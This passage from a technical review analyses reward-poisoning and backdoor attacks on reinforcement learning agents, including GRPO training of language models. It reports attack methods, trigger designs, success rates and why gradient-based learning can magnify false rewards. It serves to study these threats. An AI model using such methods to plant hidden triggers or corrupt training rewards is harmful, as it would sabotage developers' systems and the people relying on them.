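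The results for vulnerable versions are more convincing, because one successful attack is enough to show that a version is vulnerable. To show that a version is robust, the researchers would have to rule out every low-corruption attack, and they tried only the one derived from their optimisation problem. Even that attack produced the target behaviour in 12% of the supposedly robust versions of MountainCar. The growth measure is also crude, since total corruption can fall below a straight line projected from early training and still grow in proportion to the length of training.

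A developer couldn't safely use the test to certify a task such as Half-Cheetah, because the label describes the features the network has learned rather than the task. Half-Cheetah received both labels, depending on those features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that their characterisation may give no guarantee for the original task.

They also measured how errors affect the label, using artificial linear tasks with 20 states and five actions. When the margin was more than 0.1 away from zero, the label was correct at least 98% of the time despite random errors in the reward weights. For margins within 0.1 of zero, accuracy fell to 73% with moderate errors and 60% with the largest ones. Errors in the transition probabilities never changed the label, but even small errors in the features often did. In the control tasks, the neural network had to learn the features.

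## What have experiments on deep reinforcement learning found?

The guarantees for averaging don't apply to neural networks, so most of what is known about deep agents comes from experiments that attack them. Attacks that could make rewards very large or very low usually worked. When researchers kept every reward within the normal range, changing rewards alone often failed, and the attacks that succeeded also falsified other parts of the agent's experience.

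### Penalising particular actions

Xu and colleagues supplied the main early evidence in 2022. They attacked agents on eight simulated control tasks, including CartPole, LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) and Hopper (making a one-legged robot hop forwards). The agents used two variants of deep Q-learning for tasks with a few distinct actions, and four other deep learning algorithms for tasks where the agent sets continuous forces. The researchers ran each experiment ten times and recorded the score of the best policy the agent found at any point in training. This is a hard test for the attacker, because even one good policy early in training counts against the attack.

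They compared three attacks that altered rewards by the same amount:

- **Random:** add a fixed amount to the reward on randomly chosen steps.
- **Action evasion:** pick an arbitrary action for each state and penalise the agent whenever it takes that action.
- **Action inducing:** pick an arbitrary action for each state and penalise the agent whenever it takes any other.

In tasks with continuous actions, the attacks treat all actions within a set distance of the chosen action as the same. The table shows the best scores on Hopper for two of the algorithms, SAC and TD3, which reach about 3,500 without an attack. The columns give the share of training steps that the attacker could alter.

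| Learner and attack | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| TD3, random | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

The random attack had little effect here and in most other tests, which altered 0.5% to 20% of steps. On average it adds the same amount to every reward, and a constant shift usually leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But on HalfCheetah, altering 1% of steps lowered the best score by 20% for TD3 and by 29% for DDPG, another of the six algorithms.

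The two attacks that penalised particular actions usually did much more damage. The damage also depended on the learner. When action evasion altered 1% of steps in Hopper, TD3's score fell to 159, while SAC's still reached 2,220.

An allowance of 1% is 6,000 of Hopper's 600,000 training steps. As in the example of the red and blue banners, this can cover nearly every sample of a penalised action, because the agent soon stops taking it. In MountainCar, Xu and colleagues found that agents rarely took the penalised actions after the first few rounds of training, and they attribute the vulnerability to agents exploring too little. Tabular learners have the same weakness, but the experiments didn't include any, so they can't show whether neural networks are more fragile.

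An attack that reversed the sign of every reward until it reached its limit of 1% of steps was less effective, although it looks more drastic. On Hopper, TD3 still scored 3,157 and SAC 3,521. This attack also has to alter the rewards for the behaviour it is meant to promote, so it reaches its limit early and the agent learns from correct rewards for the rest of training.

Knowing the task helps the attacker. Action evasion usually did much more harm when it penalised an expert policy's actions instead of arbitrary ones, but to do this the attacker would need a good policy before training began.

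Some attacks failed, notably against one of the deep Q-learning variants in LunarLander. Xu and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may not have met their assumption that the learner reliably finds near-optimal behaviour. The size of LunarLander's rewards may also have contributed. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100, so a penalty of 4 per step is comparatively small.

In most of the tasks, the penalties were large. Xu and colleagues report an allowed change of 3.3 to 6.7 times the average reward range per step, which is the difference between the best and worst episode scores divided by the maximum episode length. In Hopper, the allowed change was 25, although a very good agent earns only about 4 per step. A check on the range of rewards would catch such an attack quickly, so these results provide little evidence about corruption that stays within the normal range. When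 Xu and colleagues reduced the penalties in the tasks with discrete actions, the attacks had little effect.

They say their cap on the total change per episode is smaller than the difference between the best and worst episode scores, but their MountainCar settings allowed a total change of 200 when the scores differed by only 100.

### Steering an agent towards a chosen policy

Xu and Singh went further and tried to make deep agents follow a target policy. Their attack subtracts

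Δ · d(a, π†(s))

from the reward, where d measures how far the agent's action a is from the target action π†(s), on a scale from 0 to 1. In a task with distinct actions, d is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. With continuous actions, the penalty grows smoothly, so the agent can tell when it is getting closer to the target. Xu and Singh call this the "adaptive target attack", but it is non-adaptive in the sense used by Zhang and colleagues, since the penalty doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

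They tested target policies that were random, mediocre or expert. An expert policy can still be harmful if it earns a high score by behaving in a way the developer doesn't want. The table shows how far the agent's actions were from the target's, averaged over all of training. The last column gives the average range per step that Xu, Zeng and Singh calculated for the same tasks.

| Task and target | Distance, no attack | Distance, attacked | Average change to reward per step | Average reward range per step |
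|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Acrobot, expert | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| CartPole, expert | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 | 1 |
| Hopper, random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Walker2d, mediocre | 0.50 | 0.33 | 9.9 | 5 |

In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, the attack made the agent follow a random target almost completely. It needed to change the average reward by only 0.10, because the agent soon made few mistakes to penalise. In Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, the agent stayed much further from the target, even though the average change was about twice the task's average reward range.

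In other tests, the attacker had to stop once the total corruption reached a fixed limit. In MountainCar, the limit allowed full-sized penalties on about 10% of steps. After the penalties stopped, the agent drifted away from the target policy only slowly. It seldom tried the actions the attacker had penalised, so it collected few correct rewards for them.

Xu and Singh compared this attack with one that also added a bonus for every target action. The second attack altered every reward and used up the limit sooner. Once the second attack stopped, the agent received lower rewards for the target actions than before. This gave it direct evidence against the target policy, and it moved away from that policy much faster than after the first attack.

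### Three ways to plant a backdoor

Other experiments tested backdoors. TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept all place the trigger in a small share of the agent's observations during training and make the target action look good in those observations. TrojDRL uses fixed bonuses and penalties, SleeperNets cancels later rewards, and Q-Incept also falsifies recorded actions.

SleeperNets and Q-Incept both corrupt an episode's data only after the episode has finished. SleeperNets can therefore estimate the later rewards from what happened, and Q-Incept can pick out steps that turned out well.

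Rathbun and colleagues first compared SleeperNets with TrojDRL on six tasks without limiting the rewards. They measured the attack success rate, how often the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present. SleeperNets reached 100% on every task, and its agents kept at least 96.5% of their normal score. A version of TrojDRL that did not override the agent's actions ranged from 57% on Highway Merge, a simplified driving task, to 99.8% on the Atari game Breakout. In Car Racing, TrojDRL's agents kept only 27% of their normal score, so a developer would almost certainly have noticed a problem.

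These results depended on large rewards. In one set of tests on Highway Merge, the attacks used bonuses and penalties of 40, while agents in later tests on that task earned only about 15 over a whole episode.

### Success rates when rewards stay in range

In tests of Q-Incept, Rathbun and colleagues limited the attacker to rewards between the lowest and highest it had seen so far. They trained agents on seven tasks with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and repeated each test with five random seeds. They compared Q-Incept with a version of TrojDRL that could force the agent to take the target action during training.

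| Task | Target action | Steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | move right | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | move down | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | do nothing | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | do nothing | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | accelerate | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 | do nothing | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
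| Highway Merge | merge right | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The limit made the most difference on Highway Merge. With unlimited rewards, SleeperNets succeeded more than 95% of the time after poisoning 0.25% of steps. With in-range rewards, it succeeded 1.5% of the time, even after poisoning 10% of steps.

Some of the lower success rates may not be due to the attack, because an agent will sometimes choose the target action anyway. Q\*bert has six actions, so an agent choosing at random would take the target action about 17% of the time. TrojDRL's rate of 22.5% is only slightly higher, and its rate when it poisoned 0.1% of steps was 15.4%, which is below chance.

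The differences between tasks make sense if we work out how much an in-range attacker can offer. Suppose the attacker can alter rewards only when the trigger is present. The best it can do is give the highest normal reward for the target action and the lowest for every other action, a difference of R. The target action is then better only if

γ · [value of the next state after the other action − value of the next state after the target action] < R

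The left side is what the agent loses later by taking the target action. In Breakout, the player can often stand still for several steps without consequence, so this loss is close to zero and a small bonus is enough. Rathbun and colleagues give a similar explanation for Safety Car, where the robot accelerates weakly. In Frogger, moving down at the wrong time can end the attempt immediately. The choice between ending the episode and earning 1 forever is an extreme case, with a loss of 99 and a range of 1.

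In-range rewards alone therefore worked well when a single wrong action reduced the agent's return only slightly, which also limits the harm an attacker can do with one such action. Repeating the action could still be harmful. An agent that stands still for one step in Breakout may lose nothing, but if the trigger stays on the screen, it will eventually miss the ball.

Q-Incept avoids this limit by changing what the agent learns about the consequences of the target action. Rathbun and colleagues tested this on CAGE-2, in which the agent defends a simulated computer network. When they kept Q-Incept's method of choosing steps and altering rewards but left the recorded actions unchanged, the attack's success rate fell from about 93% to below 5%. Q-Incept's results therefore apply to an attacker who can rewrite the agent's memory, which is much more access than a dishonest user or a corrupted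 reward signal provides.

Poisoning more steps didn't always help the attacks that relied on in-range rewards. On Frogger, SleeperNets succeeded 46% of the time when it poisoned 0.1% of steps and never when it poisoned 0.3%. TrojDRL's success rate fell from 44% to 4%, and both attacks also did worse on Pacman at the higher rate. The additional examples may have helped the agents learn that the target action was a bad choice despite the bonus. But this can't fully explain the results, because SleeperNets improved from 20% to 56% on Q\*bert. Its success there varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

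Q-Incept improved or stayed at 100% on every task as the rate increased. It may have lowered scores on Pacman, where agents it poisoned at the lower rate scored 457 without the trigger, compared with 585 for agents poisoned by SleeperNets. Scores varied by almost 90 points between runs, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

### Why so few poisoned steps can be enough

A success rate of 100% from poisoning 0.3% of steps does not by itself show that deep learning magnifies corruption. The 0.3% is a share of all training steps, but the trigger appears only on the poisoned ones, so the attacker controls every example of what happens when the trigger is present. An agent that averaged those examples perfectly would still learn the wrong lesson, as a tabular learner would about an action whose rewards were all false.

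The percentage of rewards altered can also be higher than the percentage of steps poisoned. SleeperNets and Q-Incept adjust the reward on the step before each trigger to keep the agent's normal behaviour intact, so poisoning 0.3% of steps can alter up to 0.6% of rewards.

The network's ability to generalise lets a small number of poisoned examples affect many states, though all of these states contain the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues measured success by running the agent through a normal episode with the trigger added to every observation. Most of those game screens had probably never appeared with the trigger during training, but the agent still took the target action. A table would have had no estimate for a triggered screen it had not seen.

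SleeperNets could succeed with even fewer poisoned steps in some tasks. This required the attacker to monitor the agent's behaviour during training and poison steps only when the attack's success rate was below 100%. In Breakout, this reduced the share of poisoned steps to 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The test did not limit the rewards the attacker could set.

### A backdoor that changes only rewards

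*Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor attack that changes only the stored rewards, whereas the attacks above also edit what the agent observes. Its trigger is an unusual situation that can arise in the task itself, rather than an artificial mark added to observations. In CartPole, the trigger is the cart being more than 0.5 units to the right of the centre. In Hopper, it is the robot's head being tilted by 3 to 4 degrees.

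The attacker first needs a policy that performs the task normally. The target policy copies it except when the trigger is present, where it takes a harmful action, such as one that makes the robot fall. The attacker then looks for the smallest changes δ(s, a) to the rewards that make this policy best by a margin m, where Q† again stands for the Q-values under the poisoned rewards:

minimise the sum of δ(s, a)² over all states and actions, subject to Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + m for every other action a

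Ma and colleagues solved a similar problem for four stored records. A robot has far too many states for that approach, so Zhang, Lu and colleagues use one neural network to choose the reward changes and another to estimate the poisoned Q-values. They also replace the strict condition with a penalty for falling short of the margin, so the method doesn't guarantee that the target policy is best everywhere.

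The attack is called black-box because the attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm or the environment's dynamics. But the attacker still has to train or obtain an agent for the task beforehand, and needs access to the victim's stored rewards throughout its training.

They trained the CartPole agents with deep Q-learning and the others with PPO, and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives the scores for the settings they highlight.

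| Task | Margin m | Clean agent, no trigger | Poisoned agent, no trigger | Clean agent, trigger | Poisoned agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 471 | 468 | 464 | 136 |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 3,486 | 3,410 | 3,449 | 610 |
| Walker2D | 0.25 | 3,541 | 3,378 | 3,350 | 962 |

The clean agents still scored well under the trigger, so the poor scores in the last column come from the poisoning. The results depended heavily on the margin. At other settings, the poisoned agents' normal scores fell by as much as 23% in Hopper and 26% in Walker2D, which a developer could notice. In CartPole, a margin of 0.01 lowered the score under the trigger by only 5%. An attacker would have to find a good setting without being able to repeat the victim's training run.

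The attack keeps its changes small but doesn't limit the resulting rewards. In CartPole, where the reward is always 1, every change therefore produces an impossible reward. The attack also spreads its changes over many states where the trigger is absent. This helps it evade a defender who looks for a few extreme values, but in CartPole it would make the attack easier to detect with a simple check for rewards other than 1.

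Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared the size of these changes with those of three simpler attacks on CartPole. All four attacks planted a backdoor, and the agents scored 7 to 16 when the trigger was present and at least 490 when it was absent. By their measure, the changes in triggered states came to 1.64 for the new attack and between 4.0 and 10 for the others. Across all states, the gap was much smaller, with 1.58 for the new attack and 1.75 for the next best. The new attack therefore mainly moves corruption away from the triggered states, which a suspicious defender might check. The researchers report the size of the changes only for CartPole, so the experiments don't establish whether a reward-only backdoor can work in Hopper or Walker2D with every reward in range.

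### Newer attacks and tests on robots

Two attacks from 2026 get around the range limit in different ways. *CS-GBA* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on agents that learn from a stored dataset. The attacker adds a trigger to selected records, up to 5% of the data, and gives them a reward that is high but ordinary, such as the 75th percentile of rewards in the dataset, so the poisoned value is always in range. As with Q-Incept, the attacker needs write access to stored experience and changes more than the rewards.

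The Daze attack uses a malicious simulator to punish the agent with random actions instead of false rewards. It works as long as acting at random is worse than acting sensibly, which is true of almost any task worth training an agent for. Rathbun and colleagues report that Daze matched or outperformed earlier backdoor attacks in Atari games and simulated robot control, without the attacker seeing or changing the rewards. An attacker who controls the simulator may therefore have little reason to tamper with rewards.

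They also transferred a backdoor from a simulator to a physical robot. The robot had learned to cross an intersection without hitting another robot. When it saw the trigger, it accelerated and crashed.

Backdoors can be less reliable outside a simulator. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) tested several backdoor attacks on real robots that had to reach a goal without collisions. TrojDRL produced the target behaviour in 34.5% of trials. BadRL, a related attack that poisons the states where the target action would do most harm, succeeded in 57.0%. The paper attributes these low rates to the triggers, because a fixed pattern looks different under real camera conditions and the attacker can't control what the robot's other sensors detect. Its own attack, DGBA, was designed to cope with this variation and succeeded more often than either. Without the trigger, robots backdoored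 with DGBA still reached the goal in 89.1% of trials.

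## Why might gradient-based learning magnify a corrupted reward?

Experiments have shown that attackers can mislead deep agents, but not that deep agents are easier to mislead than tabular ones. They might be, because a network uses the same weights for every state, learns partly from its own estimates and trains on each stored reward several times. Some training methods also rescale rewards before using them. But a table trained in the same way would have some of the same problems, so for each mechanism we need to ask what the network adds.

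### Shared weights

After a small gradient step on one state-action pair (s, a), the estimate for any other pair (u, b) changes by about

α · (target − Q(s, a)) · [ ∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(u, b) ]

Here the gradient, ∇Q(s, a), lists how strongly each weight affects the estimate for (s, a). The bracket is the inner product of two such lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. In a table, each cell is its own weight, so the inner product for two different cells is zero. In a network it is usually not zero, so a corrupted reward for one pair shifts the estimates for others.

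A model with a single weight, w, shows how large this spillover can be. Suppose the model estimates the average reward as w in state A and 2w in state B. Rewards are 0 or 1, with an average of 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B, so w = 0.4 is correct for both. If the learning rate is 0.1 and an attacker changes one of A's rewards from 1 to 0, w ends up 0.1 lower than it would have been. The estimate for A is then 0.1 lower and the estimate for B is 0.2 lower, even though the attacker changed no rewards in B.

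Enough clean rewards from B will correct this. Suppose the attacker keeps changing 10% of A's rewards from 1 to 0, which lowers A's average reward to 0.3. The table shows where the estimates settle if each learner minimises its squared error.

| Learner | Share of samples from B | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | – | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Table | any | 0.30 | 0.80 |
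| One shared weight | 50% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| One shared weight | 1% | 0.30 | 0.61 |

When the learner visits both states equally often, sharing a weight spreads the error but reduces the largest error to 0.04, compared with 0.10 in the table. When only 1% of samples come from B, the estimate for B is wrong by 0.19, almost twice the largest error in the table. If another action in B were worth 0.7, the learner would wrongly switch to it.

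This effect magnifies the corruption, and it follows from the mathematics alone. The gap condition protects a tabular learner because each estimate depends only on its own rewards and the values of later states. When states share weights, heavy corruption of a common state can do the most damage to the estimate for a rare one.

Shared weights can also hinder the attacker. In the linear tasks of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, lowering one action's value could change the target action's value too.

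### How much one reward counts

In statistics, a data point's leverage is the amount by which a fitted model's estimate at that point moves when the observed value there changes by 1. If a table cell averages n rewards, each reward has a leverage of 1/n.

In a linear model fitted by least squares, the leverages of the data points add up to the number of weights if no feature is redundant. Suppose an agent has 10,000 rewards, spread evenly over 1,000 state-action pairs. A table has 1,000 weights, one for each pair, so each reward has a leverage of 0.1. A linear model with 20 features has an average leverage of 0.002. If an attacker changes one reward by 1, the estimate for that pair moves by 0.1 in the table and typically by about 0.002 in the linear model.

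A small model can therefore dilute corruption much better than a table because it pools rewards from many pairs. But 20 features may be too few to describe the task, in which case the estimates are wrong even without an attacker.

A theorem about learning from stored data points the same way. Ye and Yang (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, designed an algorithm for which corruption in a linear task adds an error of at most the order of

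C · d / n

where C is the total corruption, d the number of features and n the number of episodes. This matches the known lower limit, so no algorithm can do better in general. A table needs one feature for each state-action pair, which makes d as large as it can usefully be. By this measure, a table is more exposed than a model with fewer features. But the algorithm has to know C in advance and adjusts the weight of each sample according to how uncertain it is. Ordinary deep learning does neither, so the theorem doesn't protect it.

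A large network with more weights than data points may be able to fit every reward exactly. If it does, each reward has a leverage close to 1, and the network memorises a false reward instead of averaging it with others. A table does the same when each state-action pair appears only once in the data, as it would if the states were screen images. But the table keeps the error in one cell, while the network spreads some of it to similar screens.

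Developers still have good reason to use large networks. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) varied network size and found that errors from approximating the Q-values were a minor problem only when the network was large. It did not study corrupted rewards, so it does not show how much memorisation a larger network brings.

### Learning from its own estimates

Bootstrapping carries a false reward backwards, because the estimate it distorts becomes part of the target for earlier states. This also happens in tabular Q-learning, and the limit of Δ/(1 − γ) that Zhang and colleagues proved for that setting already includes the effect. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) makes a similar point about tabular learning, where corruption biases both the current reward and the estimate of later rewards. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is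 therefore not evidence that neural networks are more fragile than tables.

What shared weights can do is remove the limit altogether. In a table, an error in the next state's value shrinks by a factor of γ each time it passes to the state before, so the total stays finite. To see how this can fail, take the model with one weight again. This time, A always leads to B with no reward, and B ends the episode with no reward, so every true value is 0 and w = 0 is correct. An attacker changes one of A's rewards to 1, which raises w to 0.1. Let γ be 0.9. On the next clean visit to A, the estimate is w, but the target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, so

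w ← w + 0.1 · (1.8w − w) = 1.08w

Each further update on A increases the error by 8%, so after 30 updates it is ten times as large. In a table, clean rewards would have reduced it to about 4% of its original size.

Updates on B shrink w instead. The estimate is 2w and the target is 0, so each update multiplies w by 0.6. The error dies out as long as the learner updates B at least once for every six updates on A. An agent that trains on complete episodes meets this condition because it updates both equally often. The error might not die out if the agent trains on an unbalanced dataset or replays some experiences much more than others.

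Any random reward noise, or a starting weight other than zero, would set off the same growth without an attacker, so the developer would probably see training fail long before anyone tampered with it. Corruption can make an unstable system go wrong in this way, but the instability is a poor way to plant a particular behaviour unnoticed.

Because the Q-learning target uses the highest estimate of any action, it rises when a false reward lifts one action's estimate above all the others, but stays the same when a false reward lowers the estimate of an action that was already worse than the best. This is true of tables too, but there a false reward can only distort the estimates of actions the agent has tried. A network can also raise the estimate for an action the agent has never taken in that state. An online agent will probably try that action and discover the mistake, but an agent that learns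 from a fixed dataset can't.

### Reusing old rewards

Deep Q-learning agents usually store past experiences and train on random batches of them, a technique called experience replay. If an agent stores one experience per step and trains on a batch of 32 every four steps, it draws eight experiences for each one it stores. Each reward, corrupted or clean, is therefore used in about eight updates. If 1% of the stored rewards are false, about 1% of the rewards in the batches are too, so the repetition doesn't increase their share of the training. It does give a large network more chances to memorise them.

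Prioritised replay can increase that share. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) introduced this method, which replays experiences more often when the target and the current estimate differ more, because the agent has more to learn from them. The paper warned that this difference can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy.

A simple case shows how much it matters. An action always gives a reward of 1, and nothing happens afterwards. An attacker changes 1% of the stored rewards to 0. A plain average gives 0.99. Now suppose the agent replays each reward with a probability proportional to its distance from the current estimate, q. The size of each update is also proportional to that distance, so the pull on the estimate grows with the distance squared. The estimate settles where the pulls balance:

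0.99 · (1 − q)² = 0.01 · q², so q ≈ 0.909

The error is about 0.09 instead of 0.01, but the result is very different when the honest rewards vary. The next table repeats the calculation for actions whose honest rewards are sometimes 0. The attacker again changes 1% of all samples from 1 to 0.

| Chance that an honest reward is 1 | Fall in the plain average | Fall in the estimate with prioritised replay |
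|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.091 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.005 |

When honest rewards are like coin flips, a false 0 looks the same as any other 0 and gets no extra replays. In that case, prioritised replay halves the effect of the attack. Prioritised replay magnifies corruption most in tasks where every false reward is a surprise, which are also the tasks where a defender could find the false rewards most easily.

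This all happens in a single table cell, so the replay method causes it, not the network. It also describes the crudest version of the method. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) explains that overfitting is inevitable if the agent samples directly in proportion to the error. The usual remedies are to make the priorities more equal and to give oversampled experiences less weight in each update. If the weights completely cancel the extra sampling, the estimate returns to the plain average.

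Using a neural network does seem to make a difference. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) compared a table with a small neural network on a chain of 50 states, where the only reward was 1 for reaching the right-hand end. Both learners estimated the values for an agent that moved at random. Simple prioritised replay helped the table learn faster than uniform replay did, but it made the network's estimates worse before they improved.

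Panahi and colleagues suggest that the agent replayed the final, rewarded step too often, so the network raised its estimates for nearby states too far. This created new errors, which led to more replays. The problem shrank when the researchers computed targets from an older copy of the network, called a target network, and updated that copy less often, which supports this explanation.

The rewards in that comparison were uncorrupted, so it shows that the mechanism exists but not that an attacker can use it. In another test with networks, Panahi and colleagues added noise that averaged zero to the final reward. The noise hurt the simple method's performance even after careful tuning, but the standard version with its usual remedies still performed well.

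### Rescaling rewards within a group

Policy-gradient methods scale their updates by the advantage, a measure of how much better an action did than expected. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method for training language models, calculates advantages by comparing several answers to the same prompt. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, give the formula as

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

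Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight answers and all of them are wrong. Seven score 0, but an attacker gives the eighth 0.01. The mean is 0.00125 and the standard deviation is about 0.0033, so the eighth answer gets an advantage of

(0.01 − 0.00125) / 0.0033 ≈ 2.65

and each of the others gets −0.38. If the attacker had given the answer a full 1, the mean and the standard deviation would both have been a hundred times larger, and the advantage would still have been 2.65.

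| False reward | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.65 | 0.00875 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.875 |

The last column corresponds to Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, *Noise-corrected GRPO*, 2026). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division, not the subtraction, as the step that changes what the method optimises. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantage about three times as large for a false reward of 1, consistent with the figure that *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives for groups of eight, and about 300 times as large for a false reward of 0.01.

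Small differences in the program change this result only slightly. If the program uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight before taking the square root, the advantage is 2.47. Many programs also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.0001 would lower the advantage only from 2.65 to about 2.57, but it would lower the advantage of a false reward of 0.0001 to about 0.66.

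The other rewards in the group matter much more. If another answer earns an honest 1, the answer with the false 0.01 gets an advantage of −0.35, hardly better than the −0.38 of the answers that scored 0. A tiny false reward therefore has a large effect only when the honest rewards in the group are equal or nearly equal, for example because the prompt is too hard for the model.

This magnification also requires a reward that can take values between 0 and 1. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that when eight answers score either 0 or 1 and are not all the same, the standard deviation must lie between about 0.33 and 0.5. Dividing by it therefore changes the scale of the update by a factor of at most 1.51 from one group to another. If the reward is instead the share of people who agree with an answer, one vote out of 40 can have the same effect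 as a unanimous vote, a fortyfold magnification that they describe as a worst case. One of their training runs with averaged votes went badly wrong, but another that controlled answer length trained normally.

The effect is most extreme in groups of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation then leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. Answers that score 0.500 and 0.501 get advantages of −1 and +1, so an attacker who changes one reward by 0.002 can reverse which answer the model learns to prefer.

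Unintentional noise in the rewards has the same effect as a small attack. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in GRPO's gradient estimate has a lower bound that rises as the rewards for a prompt become more alike. If their variance is a hundred times smaller, the lower bound on the mean squared error is a hundred times larger, other things being equal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

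A table that stored one preference for each possible answer and used the same advantages would make the same mistake as a neural network. But a network can also spread the effects to other prompts. Blagoev and colleagues point out that GRPO applies one advantage to every token, or word fragment, of an answer, so a wrongly high score also reinforces irrelevant content. In a table, this would affect only that answer, but a network can start producing the same content in response to other prompts.

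Some optimisers, the programs that turn gradients into weight changes, rescale in a similar way. Adam, a common one, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of the gradient's recent size. If gradients have been close to zero for a long time, a false reward of 0.01 can change the weights about as much as a false reward of 1. This would also happen with a table trained with Adam.

### What keeps the damage down

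Deep learning can also reduce the effect of false rewards. Training on random batches from a large memory dilutes a sudden attack, though it doesn't protect against a steady bias. In the banner example, three zeros in a row were enough to mislead a learner that had a learning rate of 0.1 and updated on each reward as it arrived. Those zeros would have almost no effect if the learner instead drew batches from a memory of hundreds of thousands of honest rewards for the same banner.

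Other safeguards limit the effect of large errors. Gradient clipping caps the size of each batch's gradient, and robust loss functions limit the gradient from each sample. One such function, the Huber loss, is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With the usual threshold of 1, an error of 50 produces no larger a gradient than an error of 1. These safeguards work well against impossible rewards. But in a one-step task where the reward is 0 or 1, a false 0 causes an error of at most 1, so the Huber loss treats it exactly as the squared error would.

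Target networks slow the feedback between estimates and targets. In the example where the error grew by 8% with each update on A, 100 such updates in a row would multiply it by about 2,200. If the learner computes its targets from a copy of w that stays fixed during those updates, the error grows only by a factor of 1.8. It grows by the same factor again after the copy is refreshed, so the target network delays the failure but doesn't prevent it.

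Random mistakes in the rewards can even weaken GRPO's updates. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the average advantage shrinks if correct and incorrect answers each have a fixed chance of being scored wrongly. Their proof covers random errors, whereas an attacker would choose which answers to favour.

### Has anyone compared a table with a network?

No published experiment appears to apply the same in-range corruption to a tabular learner and a neural network while keeping everything else equal, though several come close.

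In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) trained different algorithms on CartPole, where the maximum score was 200. In the noisy version, they randomly changed some of the usual rewards of 1 to −1. The table shows the average scores for Q-learning, SARSA and DDQN, a form of deep Q-learning.

| Noise rate | Q-learning | SARSA | DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 170 | 165 | 188 |
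| 0.3 | 135 | 144 | 169 |
| 0.7 | 57 | 13 | 12 |

The deep learner, DDQN, did best at the two lower noise rates and worst at the highest. Its low score at the highest rate may mean that it learned the corrupted reward well, not that networks collapse under heavy corruption. If the noise rate is the chance that a reward turns into −1, the average reward per step is 0.8 at the lowest rate, 0.4 at the middle one and −0.4 at the highest. When the average is negative, the agent gets the most reward by dropping the pole immediately. An agent that moves at random keeps the pole up for about 20 steps, so DDQN's score of 12 suggests that it had learned to drop it. On this reading, DDQN learned the corrupted task better than Q-learning did, and there is no sign of magnification.

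The comparison has other limitations. The algorithms differ in more than how they store values, and the paper's main text doesn't specify how Q-learning and SARSA represented CartPole's continuous states. The false reward of −1 is also outside the range of clean rewards.

Besides Q-learning, the grid tests in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* included natural policy gradient, which learns by gradient steps, and a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. The table shows the average total reward when the attacker could corrupt 40% of steps.

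| Learner | No attack | Attack trained against Q-learning | Attack trained against the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 226 | 225 | 239 |
| Natural policy gradient | 242 | 228 | 244 |
| Transformer | 307 | 206 | 144 |

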